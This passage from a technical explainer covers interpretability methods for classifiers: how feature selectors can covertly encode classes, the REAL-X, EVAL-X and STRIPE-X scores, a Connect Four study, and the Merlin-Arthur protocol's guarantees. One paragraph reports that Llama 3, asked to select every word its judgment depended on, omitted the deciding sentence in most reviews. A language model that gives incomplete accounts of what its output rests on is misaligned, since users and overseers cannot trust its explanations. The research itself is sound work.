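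If the input leaves the class uncertain, the selector can encode the degree of uncertainty too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a text example in which the selector shows a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020) calls the same failure a "combinatorial shortcut", in which the predictor learns to use the pattern of hidden entries and ignore the values.

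Joint training can also leave out an important entry without using an obvious code. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, a heart scan will help predict survival. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which image to show, without showing the level itself. The type of image then indicates whether the level was abnormal, so giving the predictor the level as well would add nothing. Jethani and colleagues call such entries control flow features and prove that the best jointly trained selector leaves them out.

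### Training the predictor on random masks

To fix this, they train the predictor separately. For each training input, they toss a coin for each entry to decide whether to hide it, and the predictor learns to name the class from the entries that remain. The coin tosses don't depend on the input, so the pattern of hidden entries carries no information about the class. This predictor is the same as the surrogate of Frye and colleagues, except that it can also learn from the true classes. If it does, a perfect fit gives the true probability of the class given the shown values.

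Jethani and colleagues use this predictor in two ways. EVAL-X scores any method's selections by the predictor's accuracy on them. REAL-X trains a selector to choose a small set of features from which the predictor does well. They compared REAL-X with two earlier methods that train the selector and predictor jointly, L2X (Chen, Song and colleagues) and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X. On handwritten digits, a classifier that sees the whole image is 97.8 per cent accurate.

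| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel shown | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits is right about 10 per cent of the time, so the single pixel gives the independent predictor almost no information. The most useful comparison is between REAL-X and BASE-X, which share an optimisation procedure but differ in how the predictor learns. The figure for L2X is somewhat unfair. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of the full classifier's, and that rule favours the setting with the most encoding.

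They also tested chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X had an accuracy of 75.0 per cent with its own predictor and 54.0 per cent under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These rankings are good evidence that REAL-X's selections make sense to an expert, but they can't show which parts of the image led the selector to choose them.

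In three synthetic datasets, the sign of one entry determined which of two formulas generated the class. REAL-X always selected this entry, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. However, REAL-X also selected more irrelevant entries. In one dataset they made up 10.7 per cent of its selections, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

EVAL-X is poor at detecting this kind of omission. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* treats a 10 per cent drop in accuracy as the sign of encoding. On the same synthetic dataset, INVASE's accuracy fell only from 71.3 to 66.8 per cent, and L2X's rose from 67.1 to 68.4 per cent, although L2X usually hid the deciding entry.

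The random masks used to train EVAL-X are a weakness. If each of 784 pixels has an even chance of being hidden, a mask leaves 392 pixels visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14. In 500 passes over 60,000 training images, a mask that shows fewer than 300 pixels will probably never occur. EVAL-X therefore scored the single pixels selected by L2X without having been trained on images that empty. The result of 11.4 per cent is still plausible, because one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but scores for features of 20 or 50 pixels are less trustworthy. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against separate models trained on each subset of entries and found similar scores, but nobody can train a separate model for every subset of an image's pixels.

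### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the difference between message and feature into a definition. Let $E_v = 1$ if the selector chooses the positions $v$. The selector encodes if, for some values $a$ that it shows with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

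In words, someone who knows the values at $v$ can still learn about the class from the selector's choice of $v$. In the sea example, the left-hand side is 1 for boats and the right-hand side is 0.5. A selector that shows the same positions for every input never encodes, because its choice gives no information about the class.

The definition covers cases where the shown value looks relevant. For example, a selector might read that a film was "not great" but show the word "terrible", which described the reviewer's day, because "terrible" is the stronger sign of a bad review. The definition also covers the troponin example.

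Random masks don't prevent all encoding, as a small example shows. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coins, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the class equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The selector may show only one coin, so it looks at $c$ and shows $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0. The shown value then matches the class 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only the value of $a$, and not why it was chosen, should expect a match with probability 0.7, because $a$ is irrelevant half the time. The value shown by the selector therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about the class, while the value of $a$ alone carries 0.12 bits.

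A predictor trained on random masks correctly outputs 0.7. But with the encoding selector, its average log probability for the true class is −0.44 (in natural logarithms), compared with −0.61 if the selector always shows $a$ and −0.69 if it always shows $c$. The encoding selector scores higher because it uses $c$ to choose the coin that is right more often. Its average precision is also higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.58 for always showing $a$. So a training method that rewards either quantity will produce selectors of this kind.

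Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X on synthetic data with this structure, limiting it to one entry, and its selections matched those of the encoding selector on at least 80 per cent of inputs. In the earlier experiments REAL-X could select any number of entries, with a penalty for selecting more, and it included the deciding one. Whether the shown coin is a bad explanation depends on the question. The coin's precision of 0.7 is genuine, unlike the sea's, but the user doesn't learn that $c$ matters.

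Puli and colleagues proved that an encoding selector never achieves the best possible EVAL-X score if it can show any number of entries. The coin example shows that this guarantee no longer helps when the number of entries is limited. ROAR, an older test, removes the selected entries and measures how well a newly trained model predicts from the rest. It gives the encoding selector a perfect score because, once $a$ is removed in the cases where it mattered, $b$ and $c$ don't help prediction at all.

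Their own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight times the average mutual information between $E_v$ and the class, given the shown values, and it is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. For the coins this information is 0.10, so with their weight of 20 the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. They prove that for any encoding selector and any non-encoding one, the encoding one scores lower if the weight is large enough. The necessary weight depends on the pair, so a fixed weight can be too small when the encoding is slight.

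The test of EVAL-X and STRIPE-X used pictures cut into four patches. A colour patch determined whether the top-right or bottom-right animal decided the class. Higher scores are better, and a selector that doesn't encode should never score below −0.69 on either.

| What the selector shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
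| Deciding animal without the colour | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Patch position as a code for the class | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the deciding animal without the colour for every picture. STRIPE-X scores this selector below the threshold only because of the chosen weight. With a weight of 10, the same measurements would give a score of −0.64.

Puli and colleagues also asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and select the words that mattered. Each review contained one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. They told the model to select every word its selection depended on. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The experiment shows that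 an instruction can fail to prevent encoding, but it gives little evidence of how common encoding is because it used one model on artificial reviews.

The definition is exact, but applying it requires the conditional distribution again. The penalty depends on the probability of the class given the shown values, and the probability of the selection given the shown values and the class. For a patch that occurs in only one image, both must come from trained models. Puli and colleagues name this as a limitation and cite an experiment on retinal images in which small selections scored higher than the whole image, which can't happen with exact probabilities.

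### Connect Four with hidden colours

In a game, one can measure the value of partial information by having someone play with only that information. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four. They hid the colours of some pieces during training but always showed which fields were occupied, so the networks could still make legal moves. Games suit this approach because a random arrangement of pieces is often a possible position. Hiding random pixels of a photograph removes less information, because the neighbouring pixels usually reveal them.

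In each turn they first chose at random what share of the pieces would have their colours hidden, up to a maximum, and then chose those pieces at random. With a maximum of 100 per cent, boards with almost all colours hidden come up as often as boards with almost none hidden, which avoids the gap in the coin-toss masks. The table shows the networks' results against a search program that simulates up to 2,000 games per move, and how many moves the networks predicted correctly in a perfectly played 41-move game.

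| Colours hidden in training | Wins, 500 simulations | Wins, 1,000 simulations | Wins, 2,000 simulations | Correct moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

A single network has to learn to act on every possible set of shown pieces, and it plays considerably worse than an ordinary network even when it sees everything. For a bank or a hospital, a drop in performance this large would be a strong reason to keep the ordinary classifier and explain it another way.

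Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta then ran a tournament between attribution methods, using the network trained with up to half the colours hidden. Each method scored how important each piece was to the move the network would make on the full board. The network then chose its actual move with only the colours of the top-scoring half visible. Every pair of methods played 1,000 games. The three best methods performed about equally well: DeepShap, a fast approximation of Shapley values; guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network by a modified gradient rule; and a direct search for a small set of pieces that preserves the move.

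A separate check used 500 final positions in which the network was at least 90 per cent sure of a winning move. The three pieces that form a line of four with this move should be the most relevant. Shapley values computed only from boards with at least half the colours shown found two or more of the three in at least 75 per cent of positions. Including boards with fewer colours shown made the results worse, and several quick heuristic methods beat the Shapley values at this task. The direct search often found pieces that led to the right move for a different reason. So the tournament rewards any selection that produces a good move, much as EVAL-X rewards the encoding selector in the coin example.

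The emptier boards caused trouble because even the network trained on them made essentially random moves when more than half the colours were missing. Its training rewarded good moves, and with so little information there often isn't one. A predictor trained on log probabilities still has a well-defined target, the class probabilities given the features it receives, but no one can check every output. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) faces this difficulty in the code-breaking game Mastermind, where it trains one network to handle partial inputs and another to learn Shapley values from the first. Exact values are available for comparison only in a small version of the game. In a larger version, a low training error for the second network shows only that it agrees with the first.

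For classifiers, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta suggest adding the answer "I don't know" and penalising it less than a wrong answer during training. The network then has a correct response to a feature that fits several classes, and guessing risks a larger penalty.

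## How does the Merlin-Arthur protocol define an informative feature?

Wäldchen and colleagues add a second selector, which they train to make the predictor name the wrong class. They do this to keep the first selector and the predictor from settling on a code, such as using sea to signal a boat. Roughly, a feature counts as informative if the predictor can safely act on it without knowing which selector chose it. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

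### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover sends messages to a verifier, who decides whether a statement is true. The prover has unlimited computing power but may cheat, while the verifier follows the rules but has limited computing power. Suppose the statement is that 8,633 is not prime. Finding a factor of a large number can take a lot of computation, but if the prover sends 89, the verifier needs only one division to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. If the number were prime, no message would pass this check.

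Such a system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound, meaning that any prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one. In 1985 László Babai described protocols of this kind, calling the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur. In one of them, Merlin sends a single message and Arthur tosses coins while checking it. Arthur must accept a true statement with probability at least 2/3 if Merlin sends the right message, and a false one with probability at most 1/3 whatever Merlin sends. Repeating the check makes both error probabilities as small as needed.

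For a classifier, the statement is something like "this photograph shows a boat", and the message is a feature of the photograph. Completeness and soundness are weaker here than in an interactive proof, where both hold for every statement and soundness holds against every prover. Here they are averages over data, and in practice researchers measure soundness against one particular adversary.

### The three players

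Wäldchen and colleagues assume there are two classes, −1 and 1, and that every data point $x$ has exactly one class $c(x)$. Merlin and Morgana are selectors, written $M$ and $\widehat M$. Arthur is a function $A$ that maps a feature to −1, 1 or 0, where 0 means "Don't know".

The selectors see the whole data point, and in the theory they can also use its true class, while Arthur sees only the feature. The function $A$ has no input for the sender, so Arthur gives the same answer to a feature whether it came from Merlin or Morgana, and the proof below depends on this.

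Two numbers describe how well the players do. If $\mathcal D_l$ is the distribution of data points in class $l$, then

$$\text{completeness} = \min_{l}\, \mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_l}[A(M(x)) = l],$$

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \max_{l}\, \mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_l}[A(\widehat M(x)) = -l].$$

Completeness and soundness both refer to the class in which Arthur does worse. "Don't know" counts as a failure when Merlin chose the feature and as a success when Morgana did. An Arthur that always answers "Don't know" therefore has perfect soundness but zero completeness. An Arthur that always answers "boat" scores zero on both, because it gets every island wrong.

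With more than two classes, soundness can be defined in more than one way. *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (Turan) subtracts from 1 only the probability of the most frequent wrong class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the probability of any wrong class. If Morgana gets Arthur to name one wrong class in 6 per cent of cases and another in 4 per cent, soundness is 94 per cent by the first definition and 90 per cent by the second, which is safer to report.

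### How Morgana breaks the code

The 500 boats and 500 islands from the earlier example were all photographed with the same sea and sky. Wäldchen and colleagues describe what happens to the code in four stages.

At first, Arthur answers "boat" to the sea and "island" to the sky. Morgana shows him the sky in a photograph of a boat, and he answers "island". Every photograph contains both features, so she can mislead him every time, and soundness is zero even though completeness is 100 per cent.

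Training penalises these wrong answers, so Arthur switches to "Don't know" for both features, and soundness rises to 100 per cent. But Arthur can't tell who sent a feature, so Merlin now gets the same answer and completeness drops to zero. In the last stage, Merlin switches to features that occur in only one class, perhaps the hull of the boat and a palm tree on the island. Morgana can't find a hull in a photograph of an island without boats, so Arthur can safely name a class for these features, and both scores reach 100 per cent.

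*Interactive Classification 2* gives the general reason. If Arthur accepts a feature as evidence for a class it is unrelated to, the feature must also occur in data points of the other class, where Morgana can select it.

The four stages describe incentives, and real training doesn't have to pass through them. Anil and colleagues (2021) studied when such a game reaches perfect completeness and soundness, assuming that a perfect strategy exists. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that there is often no perfect strategy when the size of the feature is limited, so they wanted a result that would still be useful when Arthur sometimes fails.

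### Average precision

To judge a selector, Wäldchen and colleagues average the precision of the features it picks over all cases:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\,\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\,c(x)=c(y) \mid M(y)\subseteq x\,]\,\bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the case being explained and $x$ is a second random data point. Any $x$ that contains the feature counts, regardless of what Merlin would have shown for it. The code with the sea and the sky therefore has an average precision of only 0.5.

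Average precision gives a lower bound on mutual information. For a single case, the entropy of the class among the data points with the feature is $H_b$ of the precision, where $H_b(p)$ is the binary entropy, the function of $p$ given earlier for two classes. The graph of $H_b$ bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Subtracting from the entropy of the class gives

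$$\mathbb E_{y}\bigl[I(c(x);\,M(y)\subseteq x)\bigr] \;\ge\; H(c(x)) - H_b\bigl(\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M)\bigr).$$

For example, suppose the classes are equally common and Merlin's features have precision 1 in half the cases and 0.8 in the other half. The average precision is 0.9, so the bound guarantees 0.53 bits. The true average is 0.64 bits. The bound is lower because it depends only on the average precision, and it would equal the true value if all features were equally precise.

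Wäldchen and colleagues state their main results in terms of precision because the binary entropy becomes infinitely steep as precision approaches 1. At a precision of 0.999, the remaining entropy is still 0.011 bits, more than ten times the 0.001 shortfall in precision. Also, if we know only that the average precision is at least $p$, we can put $p$ into the bound only when $p$ is 0.5 or more, because below that the entropy rises with precision.

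The inequality holds for the mutual information that Wäldchen and colleagues use, which considers only data points that contain the feature. Turan and colleagues repeat the inequality but treat the feature's presence as a variable with two values, as in the textbook definition, and the inequality is false under that definition. Suppose that 1,000 data points are split evenly between two classes, and that each selected feature occurs in 10 of them, all in the same class. The precision is 1, so the inequality implies at least 1 bit of mutual information, but the textbook value is about 0.01 bits.

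A high average could still hide some bad features. Wäldchen and colleagues limit how many there can be. For any $\delta$ above zero, a random case gets a feature with a precision of at least $1-\delta$ with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\Pr_{\mathcal D}(M)}{\delta}.$$

This follows from Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches $\delta$ with probability at most $m/\delta$. Here the quantity is how far a feature's precision falls short of 1. If the average precision is 0.99, at least 90 per cent of cases get a feature with a precision of 0.9 or more. If the average is 0.9, the lemma guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 for only half the cases, and nothing about a precision of 0.9. It also doesn't identify which cases have bad features.

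### The min-max theorem

Nobody can measure average precision directly for large features, so the protocol has to supply it. Take any selector as Merlin. Arthur fails on a data point if Merlin's feature doesn't lead to the right class or Morgana's feature leads to the wrong one. The set of these points is

$$E_{M,\widehat M,A} = \{x : A(M(x)) \neq c(x) \ \text{ or } \ A(\widehat M(x)) = -c(x)\}.$$

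Every Arthur has a strongest opponent, the Morgana that causes the most failures. The min-max error of Merlin is the share of failures that the best possible Arthur suffers against its strongest opponent:

$$\epsilon_M = \min_{A}\,\max_{\widehat M}\;\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[x\in E_{M,\widehat M,A}\bigr].$$

By the theorem, there is a set $D'$ of data points, with total probability at least $1-\epsilon_M$, on which the average precision of Merlin's features is 1. For data points in $D'$, the feature therefore determines the class.

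1. Fix the best Arthur. The strongest Morgana searches all features of a data point and shows one for which Arthur names the wrong class, if there is one.
2. Remove all data points on which Arthur fails. Call the remaining set $D'$. By the definition of $\epsilon_M$, its probability is at least $1-\epsilon_M$.
3. Take a boat $y$ in $D'$ and let $z$ be the feature that Merlin shows for it. Arthur answers "boat" to $z$, because otherwise $y$ would be a failure.
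4. Suppose an island $x$ also contains $z$. Morgana can show $z$ there, and Arthur again answers "boat", which is now wrong. So $x$ is a failure and isn't in $D'$.

The same argument works with the classes exchanged. Within $D'$, no feature that Merlin selects occurs in both classes.

The proof doesn't rely on Arthur being the best one, so it works for any Arthur if $\epsilon_M$ is replaced with that Arthur's own failure rate against its strongest Morgana. A user therefore needs a perfect Morgana but not the best Arthur. For small tables, a program can play Morgana by trying every possible set of entries. A record with 14 entries has only 3,432 sets of seven, but a 28 by 28 image has more than $10^{79}$ sets of 50 pixels, which is too many to try.

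A variation on the boats and islands illustrates the theorem's guarantee. Suppose fog hides the hull in 30 of the boat photographs, and a boat is moored in front of 20 of the islands. Every island photograph has a palm tree, and no boat photograph does. Merlin shows the hull or the palm tree where possible, and the sea for the boats in fog. Arthur answers "Don't know" to the sea, so he fails on those 30 photographs. On the 20 islands with a moored boat, Morgana shows the hull and Arthur wrongly answers "boat". The failure rate is 5 per cent, and no other Arthur can lower it. Without these 50 photographs, the hull occurs only in photographs of boats, but in the full dataset it also occurs in 20 photographs of islands, so its precision for a boat is 470/490, or 0.96.

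The guarantee covers 95 per cent of the photographs, and the average precision it bounds is computed on those alone. In this example the average precision on the full dataset is also high, at 0.97, but in unusual datasets it can be as low as 0.5 even when $\epsilon_M$ is small. One can list the failures among labelled photographs, but cannot be sure whether a new, unlabelled photograph belongs to $D'$.

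The min-max error also penalises the encoding selector from the three-coin example, which scored well with a predictor trained on random masks. Let the class equal $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0, without noise, so that every data point has a definite class. If Merlin may show only one coin, always showing $a$ gives an average precision of 0.625. The encoding selector, which looks at $c$ and shows the coin that decides the class, has a higher average precision of 0.75.

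The min-max error reverses this ranking. If Merlin always shows $a$, Arthur fails on a quarter of the data points. If Merlin uses the encoding selector, an Arthur that trusts both $a$ and $b$ fails on the half of the data points where they differ, because Morgana shows the coin that doesn't determine the class. No other Arthur does better. If Merlin may show two coins, the error drops to zero when he shows $c$ together with the coin that determines the class. He can omit $c$ only when $a$ and $b$ agree. So when Merlin may show enough coins, the protocol forces him to reveal the control flow feature, at least if the players are perfect.

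### Training the players

In practice Arthur is a neural network that outputs a probability for each class and for "Don't know". A selector chooses a mask $s$, a list of zeros and ones with at most $k$ ones, and Arthur receives the image with all other pixels set to a baseline or random value. If $A(s\cdot x)_l$ is the probability that Arthur gives to answer $l$, the two losses are

$$L_M = -\log A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)},$$

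$$L_{\widehat M} = -\log\bigl(A(s\cdot x)_0 + A(s\cdot x)_{c(x)}\bigr).$$

The first loss is small if Arthur names the right class, and the second is small if he either names the right class or answers "Don't know". Merlin's mask should minimise the first loss, and Morgana's should maximise the second.

Wäldchen and colleagues print the second loss with the bracket in a different place, so the logarithm applies only to the probability of "Don't know" and the probability of the right class is added afterwards. This seems to be a misprint, because they describe the loss as depending on the total probability of the two answers, and the printed formula would penalise Arthur for being right. If Arthur gives 0.7 to the right class, 0.2 to "Don't know" and 0.1 to the wrong class, the loss should be 0.11, but the printed formula gives 2.3. Turan and colleagues write their loss in a longer form that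 simplifies to the version above.

Arthur's own loss combines the two with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_M + \gamma\,L_{\widehat M}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, Morgana has no influence, so Arthur and Merlin can go back to using a code. With $\gamma = 1$, Arthur incurs no loss by always answering "Don't know". Wäldchen and colleagues set $\gamma$ above 0.5 to ensure good soundness, while Turan and colleagues keep it at or below 0.5.

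There are too many masks to try them all, so Wäldchen and colleagues use two kinds of selector. The first is an optimiser that searches afresh for each image. It allows mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to at most $k$, improves the mask in up to 200 steps of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm (a standard method for optimising within such limits), then sets the $k$ largest values to 1 and the rest to 0. The second is a U-Net, a type of network designed to mark regions in images, which learns to produce a mask in one pass.

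A network is faster than an optimiser but less reliable as Morgana. Once Arthur is hard to fool, the network has little to learn from and its training diverges. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable again, the network takes a while to recover, whereas an optimiser finds the weakness at once because it searches each image separately. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also tried a hybrid in which Merlin is a network and Morgana is an optimiser.

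Merlin's loss contains the true class, which nobody knows for a new case. A network can learn to choose a mask from the input alone, as in Turan and colleagues' work. An optimiser needs a class to compute the loss, but a user could run its search once for each class. If Arthur is sound, the search should succeed only for the right class.

Training starts with Arthur alone on complete images. After that, each round has three steps:

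- The selectors choose masks for the training images, and Arthur's parameters change to reduce the combined loss.
- If the selectors are networks, their parameters change while Arthur stays fixed. Merlin's move so as to reduce $L_M$ and Morgana's so as to increase $L_{\widehat M}$.
- Arthur trains on the complete images again.

The printed algorithm has a minus sign in Morgana's update, which would reduce the loss that Morgana should increase. Turan and colleagues use the correct sign. They also update the selectors before Arthur, with soft masks for the selectors' updates and strict masks for Arthur's.

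Games between networks often fail to reach an equilibrium. Wäldchen and colleagues respond that they don't need one, because one can stop at any point where the players do well and measure completeness and soundness there. This is sensible, but anyone who chooses the stopping point by its test scores should measure them again on new data, since the best of many noisy scores usually overstates performance.

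### What the data has to supply

To measure completeness and soundness, the user runs each selector with Arthur once on every test case. The conditional data distribution is part of the definition of average precision, and therefore of the theorem's conclusion, but the user's calculations don't involve it.

Wäldchen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With $N$ test cases from each class, both true error rates are, with probability $1-\eta$, at most the measured ones plus

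$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, this term is 0.047 for 1,000 cases per class and 0.015 for 10,000. It doesn't depend on the size of the image or the feature. If the test data comes from a different distribution than the cases in use, one must add a second term, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event within a class. One can't determine the size of this second term from the test data alone.

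If all ships in the test data are on water and nothing else is, Morgana can't find water without a ship, so water counts as evidence for ships under the protocol. But if Arthur relies on water, Merlin has to show it, so the user can see the problem.

Even when the protocol avoids modelling the conditional distribution, precision can be uninformative in some datasets. Turan and colleagues apply the protocol to concepts extracted from images and note that when the concepts are continuous numbers, an exact combination of values almost never recurs. Each combination then has a precision of 1, as does a patch of sky that occurs in only one photograph, so the theorem's conclusion is true but trivial. Soundness is still useful because Arthur treats similar patches alike. If he takes sky as a sign of islands, Morgana can show him the sky above a boat, even though that exact patch has never appeared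 above an island. As a remedy, *Interactive Classification 2* suggests defining features more broadly, so that shifted and rotated copies of the same pixels count as the same feature.

### Soundness and adversarial robustness

Researchers already test classifiers against a different adversary, one that changes every pixel by a tiny amount. It looks for the change $\delta$ that increases the classifier's loss the most,

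$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta),$$

where $\epsilon$ is so small that people don't notice the difference. A robust classifier keeps its answer. Morgana hides most of the image but can't alter what remains. Arthur doesn't have to keep the answer either, since "Don't know" is acceptable when too little is visible. Wäldchen and colleagues regard soundness as something we should expect of any classifier that copes with partly hidden objects. Covering parts of a dog shouldn't turn it into a cat.

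Neither kind of robustness implies the other, because Morgana doesn't make tiny changes to the visible pixels and the usual adversary doesn't hide half the object.

Soundness also requires more than the example of the dog suggests, because hiding part of an object can produce a convincing picture of something else. Covering the left side of a handwritten 8 leaves something close to a 3. Arthur therefore can't safely answer "3" to those strokes alone, and to convince him of a real 3, Merlin must also show some of the blank pixels to their left. Similarly, if Arthur answers "cat" because of the outline of the cat-shaped piece cut from a black image, Morgana can cut the same outline from a photograph of a black dog.

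## How much does the guarantee say when the players are imperfect?

The min-max theorem covers only the data points on which Arthur doesn't fail, and it requires a Morgana who always finds a misleading feature if there is one. A user would rather have a bound on Merlin's average precision over all the data, with players that someone could actually train. The obvious candidate is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M) \ge 1-\epsilon_M ,$$

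so that a failure rate of 5 per cent would guarantee an average precision of 0.95. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a dataset of 14 pictures that this inequality is false.

### Fish and fruit

The dataset has two classes of seven pictures each. In class −1, six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In class 1, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin may show Arthur one fish or one fruit.

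Merlin shows a fish for class −1 and a fruit for class 1 whenever he can, and Arthur answers −1 to a fish and 1 to a fruit. This fails only on the two crowded pictures. The picture with six fruits belongs to class −1, but Merlin has no fish to show, and Morgana can show any of the fruits to make Arthur answer 1. The picture with six fish fails in the same way. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ (one minus completeness), the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ (one minus soundness) and the min-max error are therefore all 1/7.

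Yet each fish appears in exactly two pictures, one from each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information about the class. The same is true of each fruit. With 99 kinds of fish, 99 kinds of fruit and 100 pictures per class, both errors would fall to 1 per cent, but the precision would still be 0.5.

Arthur relies on the category "fish", which is good evidence because six out of seven pictures with at least one fish belong to class −1. But precision is measured for each fish separately. If we remove the two crowded pictures, each fish and each fruit determines the class, as the min-max theorem guarantees.

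### Asymmetric feature correlation

Each fish appears in one picture of the wrong class and one of the right class, a ratio of 1. Together, the six fish cover one picture of the wrong class and six of the right class, a ratio of 1/6. The asymmetric feature correlation is the first ratio divided by the second, which is 6 here. It is large when a set of features is concentrated in a few data points of one class and spread over many of the other.

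For the formal definition, let $F$ be a set of features and $F^*$ the set of data points that contain at least one of them. For a class $l$ and a feature $z$ in $F$, let

$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}[\,z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*]}{\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_{l}}[\,z\subseteq x\mid x\in F^*]} .$$

If $F$ is the set of all fish and $l=-1$, the numerator is 1, because the only picture of class 1 with any fish contains all of them. The denominator is 1/6. The asymmetric feature correlation of the dataset is

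$$\kappa=\max_{l}\,\max_{F}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\mathcal D_l|_{F^*}}\Bigl[\max_{z\in F,\;z\subseteq y}\kappa_l(z,F)\Bigr].$$

For a given class $l$ and set $F$, we average over the data points of class $l$ that contain a feature from $F$, and each data point contributes the highest ratio among the features from $F$ it contains. The final value is the largest such average over all choices of class and $F$. Averaging over data points keeps very rare features from counting too much.

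The fish give an average of 6. No other set gives more, because a lemma by Wäldchen and colleagues shows that $\kappa$ is at most $K$, the largest number of features that any data point contains, which is six here. To prove this, we assign each data point of class $l$ in $F^*$ the feature it contains with the highest ratio. If a feature is assigned to a share $q$ of these data points, it occurs in at least that share, so the denominator of its ratio is at least $q$. The average ratio is therefore at most the sum of the numerators. That sum is the average number of features from $F$ per data point, among those of the other class that contain any, and it can't exceed $K$.

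Chang and colleagues (2019), who introduced this kind of game for classifiers, assumed that features occur independently of each other. This assumption excludes the crowded pictures, but pixels and words aren't independent.

### How good does Morgana have to be?

A weak Morgana makes soundness look better than it is. But she doesn't have to be perfect. She only has to find the features that Merlin also uses, about as often as he does. Let $F_l^*$ be the set of data points, in either class, that contain a feature Merlin shows in class $l$ and Arthur accepts as evidence for $l$. The relative success rate is

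$$\alpha=\min_l\frac{\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_{-l}}[A(\widehat M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*]}{\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D_{l}}[A(M(x))=l\mid x\in F_l^*]} .$$

Suppose Merlin convinces Arthur in 90 per cent of the boat photographs that contain one of his usable features, and Morgana convinces Arthur in 45 per cent of the island photographs that contain one. Morgana's relative success rate for boats is then 0.5, whereas a perfect Morgana would have a rate of at least 1. If some features are hard for both players to find, Merlin's failures lower completeness, so the user will notice.

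Even random guessing gives some guarantee. If an image has 784 features and one of them would fool Arthur, 100 random guesses include it with probability 0.12. The relative success rate is then at least 0.12, since Merlin's rate can't exceed 1. Wäldchen and colleagues give the approximate formula for this case as the number of features divided by the number of guesses, which seems to be inverted.

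Morgana's task can be much harder than Merlin's, as in a dataset described in *Interactive Classification 4*, a later post in the blog series. Each image in class −1 has exactly $k$ non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number $S$. For each such image, class 1 contains an image with the same $k$ pixels and many other non-zero ones. Merlin shows all $k$ non-zero pixels for class −1 and any $k+1$ non-zero pixels for class 1. Arthur checks whether the values add up to $S$ or whether there are $k+1$ of them, and is always right. But each feature Merlin shows for class −1 also occurs in an image of class 1, so its precision is 0.5.

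To exploit this, Morgana has to find $k$ pixels that add up to $S$ among the non-zero pixels of an image. This is the subset sum problem, which has no known efficient solution. With 40 non-zero pixels and $k=20$, there are about 138 billion sets to try. Merlin doesn't have to search, because the only non-zero pixels in his images are the $k$ that add up to $S$.

The example is artificial, and Wäldchen and colleagues expect the surrounding pixels to make much less difference in most real data. They recommend giving Morgana an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, such as an optimiser with more steps or more starting points. But *Interactive Classification 4* states that equal strength "might be hard to prove in practice". An auditor who brings their own Morgana needs about as much computing power as the company that trained Merlin.

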